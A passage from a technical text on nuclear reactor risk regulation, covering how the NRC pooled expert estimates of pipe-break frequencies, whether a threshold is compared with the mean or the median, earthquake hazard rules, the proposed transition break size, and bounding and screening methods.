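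For the smallest breaks in pressurized-water reactors, the experts' medians differed by only a factor of 8. Most of these breaks are ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators, and four such ruptures had happened in 1,133 reactor-years. For breaks wider than 14 inches, the highest and lowest medians were about five orders of magnitude apart, and for the very largest breaks they were about seven apart.

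Panellist J in the NRC report accounts for much of this gap. J's range for the largest breaks spanned more than four orders of magnitude, yet all of it lay below everyone else's ranges. Without J, the medians for the largest breaks differ by a factor of 4,000. Panellist A's median was higher than the other panellists' 95th percentiles. A and J cannot both be right, and Budnitz and colleagues had recommended looking for this kind of conflict as a sign of overconfidence.

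Panellist C gave the highest frequency estimates for fairly large breaks in boiling-water reactors. For breaks wider than 7 inches, C's median was more than 1,700 times the lowest. Stress corrosion, in which tension and a metal's surroundings combine to crack it, had been a serious problem in the pipes that recirculate water through these reactors. All the panellists took it seriously, but C's estimates were higher because C expected a crack in the main pipes to be nearly as likely to cause a large break as a small break.

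The choice of average therefore mattered a great deal. These are the group's means before the correction for overconfidence:

| Reactor type and break size | Geometric mean (per year) | Arithmetic mean (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water, over ½ inch | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.5 |
| Pressurized water, over 7 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 |
| Pressurized water, over 14 inches | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
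| Boiling water, over 3¼ inches | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 |
| Boiling water, over 7 inches | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 |

The study team describes the difference as up to two orders of magnitude. Among the tabulated means it is at most a factor of 42, but the two averages of the panellists' medians differ by a factor of 125 for the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors. Most of the other choices the team tested, such as the shape of the distributions, mattered much less.

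A third method, mixture pooling, averages the experts' whole distributions. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to the frequency being below x, the pooled probability for N experts is

G(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_N(x)] / N

The mean of the mixture is always the arithmetic mean of the experts' means, but its percentiles are not averages of the experts' percentiles. This is because the mixture includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. If the three experts with estimates of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ each have an error factor of 3, the geometric mean of their 95th percentiles is 3 × 10⁻⁶, while the 95th percentile of the mixture is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A regulator who saw only the geometric mean would think a frequency above 3 × 10⁻⁶ unlikely, although one of the three experts is almost certain that the frequency is higher.

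### The case for the geometric mean

The team wanted a group estimate near the middle of the panel's estimates. When estimates spread over several orders of magnitude, the highest one or two largely determine the arithmetic mean, so the team thought the mean would not fairly represent the group's opinion. Earlier NRC studies had used medians in such cases. Authorities on elicitation who generally recommend arithmetic means make an exception for very small probabilities.

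Brothers illustrated the point with five experts who all estimate about 10⁻⁶ and a sixth who differs:

| Sixth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The geometric mean stays closer to the majority when the dissenting estimate is high, and the arithmetic mean does when it is low. Brothers preferred the geometric mean because most of the outliers in the pipe study were high, and he argued that it would save needless costs, "assuming the outlier was an anomaly". But that assumption is the point in dispute. Choosing the average according to which side the outliers are on reduces their influence, and here that lowers the estimated risk.

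The geometric mean does not resist low outliers in the same way. If the most optimistic of the three experts had said 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean would have fallen from 10⁻⁶ to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the arithmetic mean would barely have changed. In the study, two very low estimates for the largest breaks in boiling-water reactors pulled the geometric mean down to about a fifth of the panel's median. The median resists extremes on both sides, and for other break sizes it was close to the geometric mean.

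The team also had a statistical argument for the geometric mean. They treated each panellist's estimate as the true frequency multiplied by a personal error, and assumed that the errors had no systematic direction, so a panellist was as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric mean is then the natural estimate of the true frequency. The assumption is the weak point, because people who work from the same records and models can all be wrong in the same direction. The practice exercise supported the assumption, but only for illness and population statistics.

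Even if the assumption holds, the geometric mean is the middle of the plausible values and not their average. For the three experts, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their estimates is 4.6. If this is the typical size of an expert's error, and the analyst had no earlier opinion about the logarithm of the frequency, the expected frequency is

10⁻⁶ × exp(4.6² / (2 × 3)) = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵

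The match with the arithmetic mean is a coincidence, but someone who accepts the team's model and cares about the expected frequency should still use a number well above the geometric mean.

Another argument for the geometric mean was that its results generally agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates. They agreed fairly well with the record of small breaks, but that record provides little evidence about large breaks, where the methods differ most. The earlier estimate for large breaks in pressurized-water reactors, 4 × 10⁻⁶, is about three times the geometric mean for breaks over 7 inches and half the arithmetic mean, so it does not favour either method.

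### The case for the arithmetic mean

Suppose a regulator has no reason to trust any of the three experts more than the others. A fleet of a hundred reactors running for forty years would then have 0.4 large breaks if the most pessimistic expert is right, 0.004 if the middle one is, and 0.00004 if the most optimistic one is. The expected number of breaks is the arithmetic mean of these, 0.13. The geometric mean is 0.004, the same as the middle expert's prediction, as if the chance that the pessimist is right did not matter. The harm from accidents depends on how many there are, so a regulator who wants to limit expected harm should use the arithmetic mean.

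This argument is sound if the weights are right. As in the earthquake dispute, an unusual opinion may deserve much less than equal weight. If the pessimist gets a weight of 1 percent, the average is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Equal weights are easier to defend if the panel is a random sample of all qualified experts, and the NRC report justifies mixture pooling on that basis. But the team had deliberately chosen its panel for variety, and Brothers doubted that every panellist's expertise was equally relevant to every question.

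He also pointed out that when experts agree, their agreement can justify a stronger conclusion than any of them reached alone, which an average can't produce. If the chance of rain is initially 50 percent and ten forecasters with independent evidence each say 55 percent, the combined chance is about 90 percent. If they all looked at the same weather map, it should stay at about 55 percent. The pipe experts shared much of their data, which makes some kind of average more reasonable but doesn't show which kind.

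The NRC's outside advisers also questioned the choice at a November 2007 meeting, transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007). Robert Tregoning called the pooling one of the most controversial parts of the study. Dennis Bley, a subcommittee member, asked what he meant by saying the geometric mean was consistent with the study's objectives. Tregoning replied that the team had wanted best estimates, which it took to mean the middle of the group's opinion, and that the geometric mean was closest to this. The chairman, George Apostolakis, who had helped write the SSHAC report, called the answer "really a tautology" but accepted the geometric mean as one possible scheme.

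His criticism seems fair. The geometric mean usually finds the middle of the panel's estimates, but the team still needs a reason to base a safety decision on the middle. Tregoning's better reply was that the team had published the alternatives and that NRC staff had considered the whole spread of estimates when they chose a break size for the proposed rule.

Tregoning and colleagues declined to recommend one set of frequencies for all uses. Besides the geometric-mean results, they offered arithmetic means, mixtures, and upper confidence bounds that allow for disagreement on the panel. For breaks wider than 14 inches in pressurized-water reactors, the upper bound on the mean is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 13 times the geometric-mean figure. They admitted that having to choose puts a burden on users, but thought users were best placed to judge which results suit their purpose.

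Many users need a single number. Idaho National Laboratory's 2007 frequency for large breaks in pressurized-water reactors, 1.33 × 10⁻⁶, is close to the study's geometric mean and about a sixth of its arithmetic mean. An analyst who takes the figure from the data sheet may never notice that there was a choice between the two means.

Averaging also obscures why the experts disagreed. Panellist C's high estimates rest on a claim about how cracks develop in large recirculation pipes. If C is right, the geometric mean is far too low for those pipes; otherwise, the arithmetic mean is far too high. The most useful next step would be for metallurgists to investigate how the cracks develop.

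### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to set the weights by testing the experts. The organisers ask each expert questions from the same field whose answers are known or soon will be. For pipes, they might ask how many leaks inspectors found in a certain kind of weld over five years. They then give more weight to experts whose ranges contained the answers about as often as they should and were also narrow.

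With twenty questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below the 5th percentile, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above. The further the actual counts are from this pattern, the larger the quantity

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each interval and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

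Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. The quantity is 1.8 and the score is 0.62. Another expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, which give a quantity of 20.4 and a score of about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, gives no weight to experts below a cut-off, and uses the products as weights in a mixture. Informativeness usually varies much less than calibration, so the first expert would outweigh the second by a factor of thousands.

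That is attractive when a panel includes people like A and J, whose ranges don't overlap. A high estimate keeps its influence on the result only if the person who gave it has a good record. The organisers also don't have to look at the estimates to decide who is an outlier.

Critics object that twenty questions are too few to support such unequal weights. A couple of lucky answers can change an expert's score considerably, and the method may rely on only one or two people. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that a fair test of the weights must use questions that were not used to set them. When he tested them this way, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke and his colleagues later made similar comparisons with more studies and found that performance weights usually did better, though by less than when the same questions were used to both set and test the weights.

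For rare accidents, the harder problem is that the test may not measure the right skill. An expert may know how often welds leak without knowing how often a leak becomes a 14-inch break. Organisers can write test questions about leaks but not about large breaks, because no large break has happened. Cooke's method could therefore have helped the NRC identify panellists who were generally overconfident, but it could not have directly tested C's view of large cracks.

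### What experience since 2004 changed

The panel worked with evidence available up to about 2004. Twenty years later, the NRC commissioned a review of the panel's results because it was considering more highly enriched fuel and wanted to check the break size it had chosen using those results. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) approached the question in two ways in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*.

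They first recalculated several base cases with a newer fracture mechanics program. The results fell within or below the range the original analysts had found. For the 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurized-water reactor, no simulation produced a LOCA of any size, so they could give only an upper bound. Agreement with the old range is a fairly weak check, since the original analysts had disagreed among themselves.

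Sallaberry and colleagues then used cracks and leaks found in American pipes wider than 6 inches from 2005 to mid-2024 to update the frequency of such faults, and multiplied it by the probability that a fault leads to a break. The resulting frequencies for the three largest categories, which cover breaks over about 7 inches, were at least ten times lower than in the 2008 study. They attribute this to better water chemistry, more inspections, more resistant metals and treatments that reduce stress in welds. The panel, by contrast, had expected the mean frequency of breaks wider than 14 inches in pressurized-water reactors to more than double, to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, by the time the average reactor was forty years old.

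The new data support only the estimate of how often faults occur. To get the probability that a fault becomes a break, Sallaberry and colleagues divided the geometric mean of the 2004 panel's estimated break frequencies by the old frequency of faults. Suppose that the geometric mean for some pipe was 10⁻⁸ a year and that faults occurred at 10⁻³ a year. The probability of a break is then 10⁻⁵ per fault. If faults have since become ten times rarer, the new break frequency is 10⁻⁹ a year. An analyst who had started with an arithmetic mean of 10⁻⁷ a year would also find a tenfold improvement, but would arrive at 10⁻⁸.

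The update is therefore good evidence that large pipes now crack and leak less often than before. It is much weaker evidence about the frequency of large breaks, because the estimate of how likely a fault is to become a break still comes from the panel's pooled opinion. Bengt Lydell, one of the update's five authors, was also on the panel and calculated one of the original sets of base cases.

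## Comparing an uncertain frequency with a threshold

Pooling gives the regulator a distribution for a frequency, but a limit is a single number, so someone has to choose which value from the distribution to compare with it. Suppose that the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year. Everyone agrees that the median frequency of some accident is 10⁻⁶ a year, but they disagree about how uncertain that figure is. If the distributions are lognormal, the candidates are:

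| Error factor | Median (per year) | Mean (per year) | 95th percentile (per year) | Share of the mean that comes from the highest 5 percent of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 40% |
| 30 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 88% |

If the regulator uses the median, the plant passes in every row. If the regulator uses the mean, the plant passes at error factors of 10 and 30 but fails at 100. If the regulator wants 95 percent confidence, the plant is exactly at the limit in the first row and fails in the other two. Greater uncertainty about the accident frequency can therefore make a plant fail if the regulator uses the mean, but not if the regulator uses the median.

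### Why the NRC uses the mean

The mean is the probability of an accident in the coming year, given what the analyst knows. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the frequency is 10⁻⁶ and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10⁻⁴. The probability of an accident next year is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is the mean. The median is 10⁻⁶, as if the 10 percent chance did not exist.

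Means can also be added, so the mean of a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the means for its accident sequences. This doesn't generally hold for medians. If ten unrelated sequences each have a median of 10⁻⁶ and an error factor of 10, their medians add up to 10⁻⁵, but the median of the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who added medians could lower a plant's apparent risk just by dividing its accidents into finer categories.

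The main objection to the mean is that it can depend mostly on the highest values, as the last column of the table shows. At an error factor of 100, the highest 5 percent of values account for 88 percent of the mean, and the highest 1 percent account for 68 percent. Experts know least about this part of the distribution, and analysts often have to assume its shape, as they did in the pipe-break study.

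This is a good reason to distrust a particular mean, but not to replace it with the median, because the high values may be right. Publishing the share of the mean that comes from the tail would be more useful, because reviewers would then know which values to argue about.

Using the mean also penalises a plant only for the uncertainty that its analysts admit. If the plant's owner reports an error factor of 10 instead of 100, the mean falls almost twentyfold, although nothing about the plant has changed. A regulator who uses the mean therefore has to check whether the reported ranges are too narrow.

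### How the earthquake rules moved from the median to the mean

The NRC has also used the median instead of the mean. In its 1997 Regulatory Guide 1.165, it told applicants how to choose the safe-shutdown earthquake, the level of shaking that a plant must be able to withstand and still shut down safely. According to its *Issue 199*, which reviews later changes in earthquake estimates, the NRC set this level at shaking with a median annual probability of 10⁻⁵.

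Staff derived this figure from 29 sites in the central and eastern United States with existing plants of fairly recent design. They found each site's median probability of shaking stronger than the plant's design earthquake, then took the median of the 29 results. A new plant would then have about the same protection as a typical recent one. A median-based rule was probably also attractive because the medians of the rival Livermore and EPRI studies agreed much better than their means, so staff could set a requirement without first deciding which study was right.

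This kind of threshold is a problem because new science can change the figure it is based on. In 2004, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey suggested that the figure for the same 29 sites was really 6 or 7 × 10⁻⁵, mainly because seismologists had developed new models of ground motion. If staff raised the threshold to match, applicants could design new plants for earthquakes six times as frequent as the guide had allowed. If they kept it at 10⁻⁵, new plants would have to be considerably stronger than existing plants that staff considered safe.

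Regulatory Guide 1.208, the NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), avoids this problem by setting a target for damage. The mean estimated frequency at which earthquakes start to permanently bend important structures and equipment should be no more than 10⁻⁵ per year. These parts can usually bend a good deal before they fail, so the target leaves some margin. It also doesn't depend on how well other plants perform.

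The guide's stated aim is to make the risk of damage about the same at every site. A rule about shaking alone can't do this, because very strong shaking is much rarer relative to moderate shaking at some sites than at others. The engineering standard that the guide adopts therefore starts with the shaking that has a mean frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and multiplies it by

0.6 × R^0.8, or by 1 if that is larger

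where R is the shaking at 10⁻⁵ a year divided by the shaking at 10⁻⁴. Suppose that two sites both have shaking of 0.2g at 10⁻⁴ a year. At 10⁻⁵ a year, one has 0.36g and the other 0.8g. R is 1.8 at one site and 4 at the other, so engineers design for 0.2g at the first and for about 0.36g at the second.

By 2007 the mean was also easier to defend, because better questioning of experts had brought the rival means much closer together. In replies to comments on a draft of the new guide, NRC staff said they would still accept the older guide, so an applicant could in principle choose between a median and a mean.

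The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own nuclear sites, faced the same dispute in 1992, before Livermore's means came down. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* started from the median, as the "most stable" estimate, and multiplied it by a correction factor to allow for uncertainty. To find the factor, DOE combined the spread within the two studies with the gap between them, which put the 85th percentile at about five times the median. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean frequency is then 3.3 times the median.

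The factor multiplied the strength of the shaking instead of its frequency. DOE (1992) set it at 1.65 for the most hazardous facilities and 1.80 for the rest. A factor of 1.65 in strength is equivalent to a factor of 3.3 in frequency if shaking 1.65 times as strong is about a third as common.

This was a sensible compromise because it accounted for uncertainty without letting the extreme tail determine the result. But the calculation left out Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, whose high estimates had caused much of the dispute, so it allowed only for the disagreement that the department took seriously. It also applied the same correction everywhere, so a site that reduced its own uncertainty did not get a smaller correction. The department presented the method as interim and warned analysts not to rely on the absolute results of earthquake PRAs. It told them to run the two studies'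 hazard curves separately and use the results only for comparison. The department later cancelled the method, and DOE's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002) requires the mean curve.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A mean covers only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the distribution. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, usually called NUREG-1855, divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds, which analysts handle differently:

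| Kind | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often does a diesel generator fail to start? | Give the number a distribution and calculate the mean result |
| Model | Which ground-motion model is right? | Repeat the calculation with a different model |
| Completeness | Has the PRA left out accidents during shutdown? | Show that the omission can't affect the decision, or analyse what is missing |

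The balance between these kinds of uncertainty varies with the hazard. The NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) lists 133 sources of uncertainty that specialists raised about fires, earthquakes, shutdown and the later stages of accidents. Most of the earthquake ones were about models, so a careful probability distribution for each parameter will miss much of what earthquake experts disagree about.

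To account for uncertain parameters, a computer draws a value for each one from its distribution, calculates the core damage frequency (CDF), and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the mean CDF, which analysts compare with the limit.

When experts dispute a modeling assumption, analysts can start with an extreme case to see whether the dispute matters. Suppose the plant with two diesel generators has a total CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, of which the loss-of-power sequence contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶. The PRA assumes that the crew fails to restore power one time in ten, but some experts think that is too optimistic. If the crew always failed, the sequence would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the total would be 8.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is still below the limit of 10⁻⁴, so nobody needs to settle the dispute.

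Analysts also have to test combinations of assumptions, because two changes that each leave the total below the limit can together push it above. Suppose other experts think that both generators fail together one time in a hundred, not one in a thousand. That change alone also gives a total of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵. But if both generators fail that often and the crew always fails, the total is 5.35 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the limit.

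For an initiating-event frequency, it is often more useful to calculate how high the value would have to be for the plant to reach the CDF threshold. In this example, the plant would have to lose outside power 0.65 times a year, or 13 times as often as the PRA assumes, for its CDF to reach 10⁻⁴. Experts who disagree about the best estimate may well agree that the true frequency is below 0.65.

Analysts deal with gaps in a PRA by checking whether each known omission could affect the decision. For instance, leaving out accidents during shutdown may not matter to a request to test a valve less often if the plant doesn't use that valve during shutdown. In other cases, a rough, pessimistic calculation shows that the missing accidents add very little to the risk. If neither argument works, the owner has to extend the PRA or narrow the request. These methods don't cover accidents that nobody has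 thought of, so for those the NRC relies on defence in depth, and on monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear.

### Quantities estimated from the same evidence

The computer's random draws can give a wrong result when two numbers come from the same data. Suppose two identical valves in a row keep high-pressure reactor water out of a weaker pipe, and each fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, both valves fail with probability p². Nobody knows p exactly, but it is the same for both valves because they are identical.

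If the computer draws a separate value of p for each valve, it will often pair a high value with a low one, which can't happen if the valves really are identical. It should draw one value and use it for both. The mean of p² is then higher than the square of the mean of p by a factor of

exp(σ²)

where σ is again the standard deviation of the logarithm. With an error factor of 10, this is about 7, and with an error factor of 30 it is about 72. Analysts call the link between the two values the state-of-knowledge correlation. It is different from a maintenance error that disables both valves at once. Here the valves fail independently, and the only thing they share is the analyst's ignorance about them.

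When analysts add frequencies instead of multiplying them, a shared source of uncertainty widens the range of the total but doesn't change its mean. If the frequency estimates for ten welds each have an error factor of 10 and their uncertainties are unrelated, high and low values partly cancel and the total has an error factor of about 3. If all ten estimates depend on the same theory of cracking, the total's error factor stays at 10.

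Ignoring the link between the valves' failure probabilities makes the mean too low. Ignoring a link can also make a mean too high, as it did when Livermore treated the two numbers in its earthquake formula as unrelated. In a sensitivity test, if new evidence doubles one valve's failure probability, the analyst has to double the other's as well.

### When a credible alternative crosses the limit

Sometimes every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. The NRC review of earthquake estimates describes how, by 2010, staff had calculated the CDF from earthquakes at 96 plants in the central and eastern United States using mean hazard curves from three studies: EPRI (1989), Livermore (1994) and the Geological Survey (2008). No plant's CDF exceeded 10⁻⁴ with any of the three, so staff could conclude, without choosing between the studies, that there was no immediate danger.

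The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to accidents from all causes, so a plant close to it from earthquakes alone could exceed it once other causes are included. At some plants the estimate had changed by between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which was enough for staff to recommend further study.

In other cases an alternative assumption does cross the limit. For example, the plant's request to run for longer while repairing a generator fails if damaging earthquakes are ten times as frequent as assumed in its PRA.

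The owner can argue that the alternative isn't credible. Under NRC guidance on PRA quality, an alternative assumption is reasonable if it has broad acceptance among specialists and at least as sound a technical basis as the assumption it would replace. This stops a single unsupported opinion from blocking every request, but it can also exclude a minority view that is right.

If the alternative is credible, Drouin and colleagues suggest that the owner could refine the PRA, for example with a new study of earthquakes at the site, or change the request. Cutting the extra repair time by more than two-thirds would reduce the added risk from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁶, and staff would then normally consider the request without asking for the plant's total risk. The owner could also bring in a portable generator during repairs, or monitor the equipment more closely afterwards. These changes are often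 quicker than settling the dispute, and some of them make the plant safer whichever expert is right. If none is enough, staff can refuse the request.

### The transition break size

The NRC's pipe-break study led to a decision of this kind. The existing rule requires owners to analyse even a break of the largest pipe under pessimistic assumptions. NRC staff drafted an alternative, section 50.46a of the agency's regulations, that would keep the existing requirements only for breaks up to a "transition break size". The plant would still have to cope with larger breaks, but the owner could analyse them realistically. The owner would not have to assume that outside power fails at the same moment or that a piece of safety equipment breaks down, and could count on ordinary equipment as well as safety-grade equipment.

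As the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains, staff began by looking for the size at which breaks become rarer than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. (This is the frequency of the break. Core damage would be rarer, because the emergency cooling would also have to fail.) The answer depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Interpolating between the panel's pooled results for pressurized-water reactors gives:

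| Statistic | Break size at which it falls to 10⁻⁵ a year |
|---|---|
| Median | About 2.5 inches |
| Mean | About 3.5 inches |
| 95th percentile | About 6 inches |

Staff used the 95th percentile and got a range of 6 to 10 inches. The upper end probably allows for other ways of pooling the estimates, since Robert Tregoning told the NRC advisers in 2007 that staff had accounted for how much the results varied with the pooling method.

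Staff then raised the cutoff to match pipe sizes in real plants. The main pipes of a pressurized-water reactor are about 30 inches across, and the panel thought they were much less likely to break than the other pipes. Staff set the cutoff at the size of the largest pipe attached to the main pipes, which is typically 10 to 11 inches across on the inside. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's results gave a range of 13 to 20 inches, and staff again used the sizes of real pipes, typically 18 to 24 inches in diameter.

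For pressurized-water reactors, this settles much of the argument about pooling. At 11 inches, the pooled 95th percentile is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the arithmetic mean of the panellists' estimates is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Both are well below 10⁻⁵, so supporters of either average can accept the same line. But if the true frequency is a hundred times the panel's geometric mean, breaks above 11 inches happen about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the line is too low.

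The panel had left out some causes of breaks, so staff considered those separately. Stuck valves and blown seals make only small openings. Cranes could drop a heavy load on a pipe, but they move most such loads while the reactor is shut down. Earthquakes were harder to dismiss, but staff calculated that a once-in-100,000-year earthquake would break a pipe only if it already had a very large crack, about 30 percent of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. Pipes can also break because their supports collapse, and studies of two plants put the frequency of such breaks at about 10⁻⁶ a year.

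Staff added no margin for earthquakes, arguing in part that shaking strong enough to break these pipes would probably disable the emergency cooling too, so the choice of break size would make little difference. This is a reasonable argument about which break size to choose, but it doesn't show that the risk from earthquakes is low.

The NRC's advisory committee recommended against issuing the rule as drafted. In August 2007 the commissioners agreed to lower its priority and told staff to strengthen its defence in depth, without specifying how. Staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2010, but the rule never took effect.

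The NRC (2026) revived the idea on July 1, 2026, in a package of proposed reforms that would also sort other accidents into categories by frequency. One new reason is that plant owners want to use fuel for longer. Heavily used fuel can crumble and escape from its metal tubes during a large loss-of-coolant accident. With realistic assumptions for the largest breaks, owners may be able to show that little or no fuel would escape.

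The new section 50.46a would be voluntary and would keep the earlier transition break size. Owners could also use it to make changes such as running the reactor at higher power, if the added risk stayed small by the standards of Regulatory Guide 1.174. Because the panel's estimates describe typical plants, each owner would have to show that they apply to its own plant, and would have to reassess indirect pipe failures with current earthquake data. The transition break size would apply only to reactors that the NRC had authorised under its older licensing process by the end of 2015. Owners of newer designs would have to justify their own break size.

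To check that the old estimates still held, staff commissioned the update by Sallaberry and colleagues and consulted NRC specialists and two members of the original panel. The two panellists thought the 2008 estimates were, if anything, too high for today's plants, but this is weak evidence because they were reviewing a study they had helped produce.

The proposal would also require owners to inspect a sample of welds in pipes larger than the transition break size. The panel had assumed that inspections would continue at the usual rate, but the industry is looking for ways to inspect less often, and staff don't know how that would affect the frequency of breaks. Inspections would test the estimates better than another round of opinions, because they could find cracks in large pipes before a pipe breaks.

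## Bounding the frequency, or designing so that it matters less

Staff chose the transition break size cautiously, but they still needed frequency estimates. Regulators in the 1960s, who had no such estimates, picked severe accidents and required designers to show that a plant could withstand them. White defines this approach, called deterministic, as assessing safety without considering how often an event happens. Many reactor rules still work this way. Regulators also fall back on this approach, and on a few related practices, when they don't trust any frequency estimate.

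### Assuming the worst credible event

The best-known example is the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. This is a design-basis event, so the owner must show, under conservative assumptions, that the plant can withstand it. According to the NRC, design-basis events also determine which equipment must meet the strictest quality standards. Nobody has to know how often the largest pipe breaks, because the emergency cooling must be able to handle a break however rare it is.

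This is safe only if nothing worse is credible, and deciding what is credible still means judging frequency, just without a number. If the steel vessel around the reactor core burst, the emergency pumps might not keep the fuel covered. Regulators don't require plants to withstand that. They rely on strict rules for making and inspecting the vessel, because they think it is much less likely to fail than a pipe. Better emergency pumps would do little to reassure an expert who disagreed about that likelihood.

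Designing for the largest event covers smaller ones only if the largest is also the most demanding in every way that matters. After a large pipe break, the pressure falls quickly and low-pressure pumps can refill the reactor, but after a small break the pressure can stay too high for those pumps, and operators have more time to make mistakes. The Three Mile Island accident was like a small break: a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

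The NRC's July 2026 proposed reforms include a newer version of the method, which bounds the harm instead of picking an accident. Analysts would assume that an extreme external event disables equipment throughout the plant, then calculate the dose at the site boundary. To limit that dose, they could count only on the physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material and on limits to how hot it can get. If the dose were below 25 rem, about forty times what an average American receives in a year, the reactor would be subject to lighter siting rules. The frequency of the event matters much less if the calculation covers the worst case.

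The draft guidance didn't make clear whether analysts had to include surges in the chain reaction that the control rods fail to stop. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) pointed out this gap in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), warning that in some very small reactors, such a surge could do much more damage than a loss of cooling.

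### Using pessimistic values

A bounding estimate is a value more pessimistic than any credible estimate. For large pipe breaks, 4,000 reactor-years without one give a 95th percentile of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If the emergency cooling fails in one large break out of a thousand, then even at this pessimistic frequency, large breaks add only 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency (CDF). That is far below the limit of 10⁻⁴, so there is no need to convene an expert panel. If the cooling fails one time in ten, large breaks could add 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly half the limit, and the owner needs a better estimate. A crude bound is therefore most useful when the rest of the plant is reliable.

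Applying this bound to the future also assumes that pipes will break no more often as they age, which is part of what the experts dispute.

Analysts can also go wrong because a pessimistic value for one question can be optimistic for another. They assume a high pressure inside the containment building when checking whether a pipe break could burst it, but they have to assume a low pressure when testing the emergency cooling, because high pressure helps water refill the core. An early NRC draft guide on alternatives to a full PRA allows a bounding analysis to be unrealistic as long as it covers the full range of events with some margin.

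### Screening out rare events

Analysts can also drop an event altogether if even a pessimistic estimate of its frequency is below some cut-off. Take airliners that pass over a plant. The NRC's standard formula multiplies the crash rate per mile by the number of flights a year and the area of the plant, and divides by the width of the flight path. With the NRC's crash rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, 20,000 flights, a target of 0.02 square miles and a path 10 miles wide, this gives

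4 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 20,000 × 0.02 / 10 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year

If the cut-off is 10⁻⁷, the analyst can ignore these flights, and could still ignore them if the crash rate were six times higher.

Regulators and standards bodies have set various cut-offs:

| Source | What the frequency measures | Cut-off (per year) | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US engineering standard for PRAs (2009) | An initiating event | 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ if core damage would also require two independent safety trains to fail | Analysts may leave it out of the PRA, with exceptions such as a burst reactor vessel |
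| Same standard | Core damage from an external hazard, calculated pessimistically | 10⁻⁶ | Analysts may leave out the hazard |
| NRC review plan | A serious release caused by nearby industry or transport | 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ if the estimate is clearly pessimistic | Designers need not protect against it |
| British regulator | A fault inside the plant | 10⁻⁵ | It needs no design-basis analysis |
| British regulator | A natural hazard, estimated conservatively | 10⁻⁴ | It needs no design-basis analysis |
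| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide (2002) | A human-caused event outside the plant | 10⁻⁷, given as some countries' practice | Designers may ignore it |

These figures measure different things, so a smaller number is not necessarily a stricter rule. The British figure for natural hazards is the frequency of the flood or earthquake, which the plant should survive, while the American figure of 10⁻⁶ for external hazards is the frequency of core damage. The British cut-offs exempt rarer faults only from the strictest kind of analysis. Operators still include those faults in their PRAs and must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

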